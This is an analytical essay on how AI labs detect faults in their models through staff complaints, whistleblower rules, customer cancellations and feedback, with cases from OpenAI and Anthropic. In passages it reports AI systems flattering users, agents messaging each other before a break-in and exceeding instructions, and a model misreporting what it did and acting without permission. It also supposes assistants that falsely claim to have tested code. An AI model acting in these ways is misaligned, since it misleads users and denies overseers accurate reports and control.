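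Google employees seem to have lost some of their power to protest together. In 2018, thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and Google chose not to renew the contract. An open letter against Google's 2026 Pentagon deal had about a thousand signatures by early May, and the company stood by the deal.

Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former staff what had changed. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, pointed to layoffs and said Google had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists after the earlier protest. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the new deal because the company had never clearly announced it. Google's competitors had accepted similar terms, so its leaders could argue that refusing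 would put Google at a disadvantage. Any of these could explain the different outcome, even if employees were no more timid than before.

Bug reports may not have declined along with mass protest. An engineer can give up on changing Google's military policy and still file reports about Gemini's coding. The two could still affect each other, since the mailing lists people once used to organize were probably also where they shared their experiences with products. An employee who has watched managers ignore a thousand signatures may also conclude that smaller complaints are pointless. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found this sense of futility in their interviews.

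### What whistleblower rules cover

Laws against retaliation can make it safer to report some faults, mainly the most serious ones. US federal rules bar companies from punishing employees who report some kinds of wrongdoing. The European Union's AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at leading AI developers.

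These employees may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They may also report violations of the act. The act defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company.

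A false test report about a revenue workflow falls far below that threshold, as do most cases of flattery and a hasty release that breaks no law. The act's special protection doesn't cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents, although more general laws may apply if they report a crime. The act also doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may tell. Even when a report is protected, the rule against retaliation doesn't require the company to fix the model.

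Companies' own policies could fill some of these gaps. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both strengthened theirs, but that both had also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that disclosures could expose trade secrets. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group, asked AI companies to publish their policies, one company replied with a cease-and-desist letter. For everyday faults, barring managers from counting critical reports against employees in performance reviews would probably help more employees than another legal protection for whistleblowers.

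### Quitting doesn't get anyone away from the model

A subscriber who cancels no longer has to deal with the model's false test reports, but an AI researcher who resigns over a dangerous model still lives in a world where other people use it. Hirschman called such harms "public evils", by analogy with public goods such as clean air, which everyone in a place shares whether or not they paid for them. In his simplest example, parents who move their child from a bad public school to a private one still live in a community where the public school educates most of the other children.

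Hirschman concluded that people in this position can have a good reason to stay. Leaving doesn't spare them the harm, and it may make the harm worse if they were among the few resisting it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, harmed another company. An OpenAI researcher who resigned the week before would not have prevented it by leaving, while one who stayed could at least have argued for tighter controls.

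The same reasoning is a convenient excuse for saying nothing. Hirschman had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their jobs, telling themselves that they could do more good inside the government. The worse the war got, the more important staying seemed, so nothing would have persuaded someone who reasoned this way to resign, and their superiors had no reason to fear that they would. Lab employees whose stock will vest next year should be especially suspicious of the argument, because they also have a financial reason to stay. It is more convincing when an employee is actually objecting and has decided beforehand what would make them leave.

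People can also leave and keep protesting from outside, as Coxon did, which can draw a bigger response than most internal memos get. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Within two days, US lawmakers were calling for new rules (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *‘AI could kill all humans’*).

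However, Coxon's complaint was about the race between companies, which he could criticize just as well from outside. Someone who wants to fix how a model reports its tests needs recent transcripts, access to unreleased versions and colleagues who can change the training. An employee who resigns loses all of these, so the public-evils argument for staying is strongest for employees who are still finding and reporting faults.

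## What happens to an employee's complaint about a model's behavior?

When an employee stays and reports a fault, colleagues still have to confirm it and find its cause, and managers have to decide whether to fix it, perhaps while other evidence suggests that the model is doing well. A complaint can fail at any of these steps, although an employee is better placed than a customer at nearly all of them.

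### A complaint about goblins

AI companies rarely tell the public what became of a single complaint, but OpenAI did in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had encountered a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to add those words to the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" 52%.

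So the researcher was right, but OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming. (A rare word that becomes 175% more common may still be rare.) A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed an even bigger rise, and OpenAI looked again. It found that most of the goblin mentions came from the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style that users could select. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest.

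OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. One training score, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to be higher for the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The habit had also spread to replies in other styles, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's output as training data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the faulty score and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed the goblin references, and OpenAI had to settle for adding an instruction to the prompt.

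Customers noticed the goblins too, but they could count only the ones in their own chats, which would never have revealed the link to the Nerdy style. OpenAI's researchers could count goblins across all of ChatGPT, examine the scores used in training and search the training data. They still took about four months after the first count to find the cause, and the fix came too late for the next model. The delay did little harm in this case, but it would have been more serious if the model had been misreporting its tests.

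### How complaints reach the people who train the model

Employees can often complain while a model is still unfinished. Cloud Native Now's *How Anthropic Dogfoods On Claude Code* describes staff using the latest research snapshots, versions of a model still in development, and giving feedback as the model's behavior changes. Anthropic also tries new Claude Code features on its employees first and releases only some of them, as Willison noted after interviewing members of the team in July 2026. Most customers see a change only after the company has decided to release it.

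The number of reports can be a problem. *Inside Anthropic's 'Antfooding'*, named after the company's word for testing products on its own staff, reports roughly one feedback post every five minutes. A complaint about the model's tone could easily get lost among reports of broken buttons. Software can do some of the sorting. One of the developers told Willison that a team can ask Claude to watch a Slack channel for bug reports, draft a fix for each and alert the engineer who last worked on that code. But if the complaint is that the model flatters people, there may be no code to correct and no obvious engineer to alert.

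Anthropic has a place for such complaints in the documents it publishes with new models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, has a section on reports from internal pilot use, and Anthropic has since given "casual reports related to alignment" their own heading. An employee's offhand remark can thus become part of a formal assessment. At OpenAI, a framework adopted in May 2026 lets employees escalate safety incidents, alongside automated monitoring and user feedback, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. First-hand accounts of how Google handles employees' complaints about Gemini's behavior are harder to find. The coding strike team is the best sign that some complaints got through, but those complaints were more about what Gemini could do than how it behaved.

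Employees can see warnings that customers can't and still not realize how serious they are. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but nobody grasped the significance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinizes OpenAI's restructuring. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to an ongoing test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July.

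### Turning a complaint into a test

A complaint has more lasting influence once someone turns it into an evaluation, because the company can then run the test on every later model, even if the employee who complained has left. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes unwanted behavior that OpenAI's existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It found that models that did better on the new evaluations also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI doesn't specify how many of the original failures were found through staff complaints and how many through monitoring.

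Some complaints are much easier to investigate than others. If an employee reports that the model acted without permission, a colleague can check the record of what the model did and write a test that repeats the situation. Somebody has to work out what is wrong first if the employee reports only that the model seems strange. OpenAI had a complaint of this second kind in April 2025 and only a short time to decide how to respond.

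### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI regularly updated its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reviewed each update. OpenAI evaluated the model's chat performance, personality, and abilities such as math and coding. Experts also had long conversations with the model, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations followed their own standards, and OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test.

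Of these checks, the ones that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those results more to track its general progress than to stop a release. The release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, although OpenAI's published rules for the model prohibited it and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems.

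The April update also changed what the model learned from users. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

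Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If thumbs ratings count for a quarter of the total, the honest answer still scores higher, by 7.25 to 6.75. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to encourage flattery. The two answers tie when thumbs ratings count for one third, so a change in the weights that looks modest to the people making it can reverse what the model learns.

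*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

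OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and patterns of use, but not churn. A person who returns every day during a trial may still cancel three months later, and many ChatGPT users had no subscription to cancel. The tests were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then treated users' approval as evidence that the model was ready.

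Some of the expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. Their impressions conflicted with a large set of good results, and OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT praised them too much. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that ChatGPT told one person a café serving soggy cereal had potential, and that others said it had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see the update had gone wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

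The withdrawal fixed only part of the problem. The restored version, GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have undone improvements in math, science and coding.

### What had the testers noticed?

OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The Times's account differs. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that HH had felt off. The Times reported that HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and was too effusive in its approval of users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

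Both accounts could be accurate if the testers discussed flattery among themselves but didn't name it in the formal review. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Both accounts also have weaknesses, since OpenAI had a reason to present the warning as vague, and the employees were speaking months later, when everybody knew what had gone wrong.

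If the testers' warning was vague, they needed help working out what bothered them. A colleague could have given the old and new versions the same 50 bad business plans and compared the replies. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. If the testers had named the fault, OpenAI could have tested for it directly. In that case, the complaint failed because the decision-makers gave more weight to usage and approval.

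The testers were still in a much stronger position than a customer, since OpenAI asked for their opinion before launch. Most of their colleagues probably had less say than the testers, who were experienced designers and knew the company's rules for model behavior well. An engineer who found HH irritating could tell the testers, but presumably had no formal part in the decision.

### Has a tester's doubt stopped a launch since?

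After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve each model's behavior before launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to acting on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If it had applied that rule to HH, the testers' doubts could have been enough to block its launch.

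Outsiders had trouble checking whether the promise changed anything. Georgetown Law found that, by late July 2025, OpenAI had published only general summaries of its repairs and had not arranged for independent verification. Usage also remained a priority. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

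OpenAI has held models back. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of its nonprofit board, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain noted that the timing and reasons aren't public. The delays may have had nothing to do with testers or model behavior.

Employees' concerns also contributed to OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to shelve an erotic chatbot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026). But the chatbot was still a planned feature, and OpenAI had other reasons to drop it. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that investors were worried, the company's advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, and its age checks mistook about 12% of minors for adults.

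The strongest evidence comes from September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was more capable than its predecessors, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission. The dishonesty is the same kind of fault as falsely claiming to have tested a workflow. Holding back the release was a change from 2025, when OpenAI mostly tracked deception without letting it block a launch.

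The company was under unusual pressure, though. It had already paused training of its most advanced models after its agents exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Test results also supported the researchers' concerns, since GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on alignment. With GPT-4o, the tests looked good and only the testers were uneasy. OpenAI has not publicly described blocking a launch because of testers' unease alone. It may have done so quietly, since a company has little reason to announce that it dropped a minor update because testers disliked the tone.

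### How often are testers wrong?

GPT-4o is a single case, and people remember it because the testers turned out to be right. Lambert (2025) pointed out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that weird models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is off about one. He estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, nearly all of them good. If testers have vague doubts about every update, a lab that always waited until they were satisfied would never release anything.

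To judge how much weight doubts deserve, a lab would need to know how often testers object to a sound update (a false alarm) and how often they pass a flawed one (a miss). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published these rates for its testers. The table compares two rules using invented figures for 100 updates, five of which have a serious fault.

| Rule for delaying an update | Flawed updates caught | Sound updates delayed | Delays that were justified |
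|---|---|---|---|
| Any tester has a doubt | 4 of 5 | 30 of 95 | 12% |
| Three testers independently name the same fault | 2 of 5 | 2 of 95 | 50% |

The first rule catches two more flawed updates than the second but delays 28 more sound ones, so it is better only if releasing a flawed update does more than 14 times as much damage as an unnecessary delay. That could be true when a chatbot with about 500 million weekly users encourages people to stop taking their medication, but it probably isn't true for a fault like the goblins. The second rule might have stopped HH if the newspaper's account is right, but not if OpenAI's is, because no tester had formally named flattery as the fault.

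If a tester has a vague doubt about an update, a lab can delay the launch for a few days to compare the update with the previous version, then launch if it finds no fault. A false alarm then causes a short delay instead of a cancelled launch. OpenAI already does something similar with its long-running model. An automated monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

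Measuring false alarms would also take planning. If a company launches a model despite a tester's doubt, it can see whether the predicted fault appears. If it cancels the launch, it may never find out whether the tester was right. Memory is also unreliable, because people recall the doubt that came before a disaster and forget the many that came to nothing. Testers would have to write down their doubts, and how sure they were, before they saw the A/B results or any public reaction. The company could then check these notes against the faults that turned up later, and release some of the versions that testers had doubted to a small group that had agreed to test them.

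Problems that employees fail to notice need as much attention as the ones they report. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding sessions had flagged every interaction that employees reported, along with others they hadn't. Those sessions involved coding agents, and testers may be better or worse at judging a chatbot's tone. GG would be a good test of whether they notice sycophancy. Altman thought GG was also too sycophantic, yet OpenAI had released it in March and went back to it in April. If the testers had approved GG without noticing the flattery, a promise to take their doubts more seriously would not have stopped its release.

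## What do lost customers and customer complaints tell a lab?

When a faulty model gets past a company's own testers, customers are the next people who can catch it. They can cancel, complain or do both. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, complaints helped companies find faults within weeks. Cancellations are much harder to trace in the published figures, partly because the companies were growing so fast.

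### How many customers have to leave?

Hirschman thought that a firm's response to exit depends on how much revenue it loses. Managers hardly notice a small loss. After a moderate loss, they look for the cause while they can still afford to fix it. A very large loss may ruin the firm before a fix takes effect. He called this relationship the firm's reaction function.

A firm does best with a mixture of alert customers, who leave as soon as quality falls, and inert ones, who stay. Suppose a firm's managers ignore losses below 3% of revenue, and the firm can't recover from losses above 40%. If 1% of its customers are alert, the managers ignore their departure. If 60% are alert, the firm goes under. If 10% are alert, the managers notice the loss, and the other 90% keep paying while the firm restores quality.

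Both limits look different for a large AI company. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on Anthropic's stock market filings, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. A million subscribers paying $20 a month would have contributed $180 million of that, or about 0.5%, so all of them could have left without causing even a moderate loss. But the five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue, and managers would notice if one of them left.

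Anthropic held nearly $96 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to survive losses that would put most firms out of business. The Nigerian railways had similar protection from the national treasury, which made their managers slow to respond. Anthropic can't be as slow, because it also had about $70 billion in purchase and lease commitments due over the following year.

### Growth can hide the losses

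Suppose a service has 1 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. In one month, 20,000 of them (2%) leave, which cuts monthly revenue by $400,000, but 30,000 new subscribers join and add $600,000. Monthly revenue rises from $20 million to $20.2 million. If a fault in the model had raised departures to 2.5% that month, revenue would still have risen, to $20.1 million. A manager who looked only at revenue would see slightly slower growth, which could have many causes.

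Companies can count cancellations, so their managers can see them even when the total number of subscribers is growing. But the count is hard to interpret. If 5,000 extra people cancel in the month that a rival launches a new model, managers can't easily tell how many left because of a fault in the company's product. If new subscribers tend to cancel sooner than old ones, churn will also rise after any successful advertising campaign.

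Anthropic grew so fast in 2026 that it could have lost a lot of business without outsiders being able to tell. Its revenue rose 144%, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, although customers spent much of March and April complaining about Claude Code. If the trouble cost Anthropic 5% of its second-quarter revenue, or about $600 million, revenue would have grown 157% without it.

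Sacra also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers from a year ago now pay about nine times as much in total as they did then, counting those who have left as paying nothing. Even if customers who had provided 30% of the earlier revenue had all left, the figure would still be 900% as long as the rest were spending nearly 13 times as much as before.

### How often do customers switch?

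Ramp, which provides corporate cards, can see what its business customers pay for. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, about 4% of the businesses that paid OpenAI in early 2026 canceled each month, and the rate for Anthropic was nearly identical. At that rate, about 39% of customers would leave within a year.

Consumers seem to cancel at a similar rate. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used email receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those without a Claude subscription were still paying for ChatGPT, a loss of about 3.6% a month. Among the 2,439 people who also paid for Claude, 72.5% were still paying for ChatGPT, a loss of about 5.2% a month. People who already had an alternative were more likely to leave, as Hirschman would have expected, although they may also have been less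 attached to ChatGPT to begin with.

Churn looks much higher among phone app users, many of whom pay nothing. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that half of light users stopped using AI apps in any given month, while about a quarter of those who had stopped came back. Heavy users almost never gave up AI altogether, but they could have switched between companies' apps, because these figures track AI use as a whole.

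Cancellation counts also leave out customers who keep two suppliers and move work between them. In January, 79% of Anthropic's business customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI. In May, 52% of the businesses that used either company used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges, so it loses revenue when one of these businesses moves work to a rival, but its churn rate stays the same.

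Ramp's May newsletter also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. That is hard to reconcile with Ramp's earlier finding that businesses were adding Anthropic without dropping OpenAI. Ramp may count a business as having switched even if it kept its old supplier, or more businesses may have started dropping their old suppliers during the spring.

The reasons for switching are harder to find than the rates, and the known ones are often unrelated to a model's behavior. When Anthropic started counting the use of outside agent tools against separate credits, some subscribers said they were moving to Codex. OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that businesses also set cheaper models as the default for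 their staff to save money.

Customers can also leave for political reasons. The daily rate at which people uninstalled ChatGPT rose 200% in a month after OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense, according to data in EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. A manager who saw only that increase might have looked for a fault in the model.

### When customers only trade places

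Exit can fail even when many customers leave. Hirschman pointed out that if every supplier's product has the same fault, unhappy customers switch from one to the next, looking for a better version that doesn't exist. Each company loses some customers and gains others from its rivals. Sales hold steady, so managers see no reason to worry, and customers put energy into searching that they could have put into complaining.

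Coding assistants that falsely claim to have tested code could produce this pattern. Suppose two AI companies each lose 20,000 subscribers a month to the other for this reason. Each loses $400,000 in monthly revenue and gains the same amount. Both might even take the new subscribers as proof that customers prefer their model.

Either company could profit, though, by fixing the fault first. If its monthly departures fell to 10,000 while 20,000 people kept arriving from the other company, it would add $200,000 to its revenue every month. This is a good reason to expect competition to work eventually, but only if customers can recognize the more honest assistant. Someone who switched because of false test reports will stay with the new supplier if they catch fewer of them, whether because the new model is more honest or because its false reports are more convincing.

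### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes in unusual detail a fault that customers noticed before the company understood it. Users had been saying for weeks that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic eventually traced their complaints to three separate changes.

The first began as a response to customers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, to high. Some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on March 4.

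Other users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. A company relying on usage figures could have concluded that they were content with it. The complaints continued, and on April 7 Anthropic reversed the change, which it later called the wrong tradeoff. Customers were objecting to a decision, so their reports were closer to dissent than to ordinary bug reports, and they got the decision overturned in about a month.

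Anthropic made the second change on March 26, to make it quicker and cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it edited a file or ran a command. The program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices, and some used up their allowances faster than they expected.

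The third change was meant to make Claude less wordy. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. The company had tested this for several weeks and found no problem. After more complaints, it ran a wider set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

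| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days | Why Anthropic's checks didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 | Tests showed a small loss of intelligence, which the company accepted |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 | The bug affected only resumed sessions, and other changes hid it |
| Word limits | April 16 | April 20 | 4 | The first set of evaluations was too narrow |

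The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code every day. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce. A change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

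Some customers routinely return to sessions they have left idle for over an hour, which Anthropic described as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he did more of his prompting in them than in new ones. A large and varied group of customers will use a product in ways that a company's staff don't, and in this case that use exposed a bug.

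Anthropic's staff could hardly report a bug that their own version of the program masked. Loyalty and fear can both keep employees quiet, but they probably had little effect here.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code, instead of the version for testing new features that many had been using. This should help employees notice the faults that customers notice, but it might not have been enough in the spring, since engineers who tried the public version also missed the bug. The word limits also passed weeks of internal testing. And Anthropic can't move everybody to the public build, because somebody has to try new features before customers get them. Its other promises may matter more, especially those to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt and to release risky changes gradually.

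### What the complaints added

Some customers did much of the investigation themselves. Stella Laurenzo, an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 of Claude's actions and found that the model was editing code sooner and studying it less beforehand. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the symptoms she described closely matched the causes Anthropic later identified, though the company's account didn't confirm everything in her report.

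Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team had answered her before the company published its findings. According to VentureBeat, he said one change she cited only hid the model's thinking from view and didn't reduce it. He pointed to two other changes, including the lower effort setting, and noted that users could raise the effort themselves. So he had identified one of the three causes, but a higher setting would have done little for a customer whose session kept losing its reasoning.

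Many customers were angry about how long Anthropic took to accept that they were right. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users suspected it of secretly rationing computing power, which Anthropic denied. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That is far more than the 3% Anthropic found for the word limits alone, but the two figures measure different things.

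Anthropic ended by thanking the people who had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples, and said they had made it possible to find and fix the problems. Cancellations could not have done this. The word limits lasted only four days, so their effect would barely show in a monthly churn figure. A subscriber who put up with the reasoning bug for a few weeks before canceling would have left after Anthropic fixed it, and the company might then have looked for the cause in the wrong version.

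Complaints were also confusing because the three changes affected different users at different times, so one person might report a serious decline while another saw nothing wrong. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints.

### Did the cancellations matter?

Several customers told journalists or announced online that they had canceled, but Anthropic hasn't published a total. Many of the critics were among Claude's most prolific users (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*), so they were probably the alert customers whom Hirschman thought a firm should worry about losing. They also had an alternative in OpenAI, which was courting frustrated Claude developers (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*) and released GPT-5.5 on the same day that Anthropic published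 its explanation.

The available figures suggest that not many customers left Anthropic for good. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* shows that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose to 34.4% in April, overtaking OpenAI, whose share fell to 32.3%. In the same article, Ramp's lead economist wrote that "Claude has gotten worse". By August, 43.8% of businesses were paying Anthropic.

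YipitData's figures are more revealing, because they cover people who were already paying for both ChatGPT and Claude when the trouble began and could easily have dropped one. They had plenty of reason to drop Claude, but about 92% were still paying for it at the end of June. A quarter had kept only Claude, and 5% only ChatGPT. Someone who canceled Claude in April and returned in June would count as having stayed, and the panel leaves out developers who pay for Claude through its API.

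The threat of exit may have mattered more than exit itself. Anthropic reset the usage limits of all its subscribers on April 23, which gave everyone a fresh allowance. It would have had little reason to do this if they couldn't leave. Claude's users were also complaining in public, where potential customers could read their complaints, much as the airline passengers whom Gans and colleagues studied tweeted more when service got worse. Anthropic was also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public that year. Those are good reasons to take customer complaints seriously even while revenue is rising, and an employee's private report creates none of that pressure.

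### The same problem in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published seven months earlier in September 2025, traced a similar wave of complaints to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

The first bug began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of those requests until August 29, when a routine change made it worse. At its peak it affected 16%, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes made the model overlook the most likely next word.

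Cancellations would have been a poor guide to the first bug in its early weeks. Suppose it seriously affected 0.8% of a million subscribers, and one in ten of those canceled. The company would have lost 800 subscribers. If 20,000 cancel in a normal month, that is a 4% increase, which a manager would probably dismiss as chance.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the right answer. The company's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to customers' conversations, particularly ones that nobody has reported, so engineers often couldn't see the exchanges that had gone wrong.

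A complaint sent through the product can give the company both a reason and permission to look at the session. A customer who cancels without comment gives it neither. But Anthropic already searches records of staff sessions for mistakes, so it can often find a fault even if the employee didn't complain.

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems customers use. This may have helped, since in 2026 it could immediately rule out a fault in its API and the systems that run the models. But the new faults were in the Claude Code program, and Anthropic's evaluations missed them at first, so it again needed customers to tell it that something was wrong.

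### Better behavior or a more pleasing product?

Claude Code's users wanted an assistant that thought carefully and remembered what it was doing, so the fixes they got also made the model more diligent. But customers don't always push for better behavior.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected to the new model's persona, which *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) called colder. On August 8, Altman promised that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, could keep using GPT-4o. He added that OpenAI would watch usage while deciding how long to offer old models, according to a copy of his statement on Willison's blog (2025). *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported that the old model was back by August 12.

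The GPT-5 backlash came only a few months after OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update for flattering people. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath (2025), in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that people's "level of attachment" to the model had surprised him. He promised to give notice before removing old models.

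Some customers complained for reasons other than wanting flattery. Some presumably had work that depended on GPT-4o, and OpenAI was wrong to give them no warning. Others used GPT-5 when it wasn't working properly. The system that chose which version should answer each question broke down on the first day, which made the model seem, in Altman's words, "way dumber". Even after fixing that fault, OpenAI could still have customers who missed GPT-4o's warmth.

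Exit may have played a larger part in OpenAI's reversal on GPT-4o than in the Claude Code case. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the reversal to cancellations, though it is hard to say how many there were without a published count. OpenAI restored the model for paying users, whose departure would cost it money directly. But it announced the change within a day of GPT-5's launch, too soon for churn to have shown much, and users who wanted GPT-4o back were complaining loudly.

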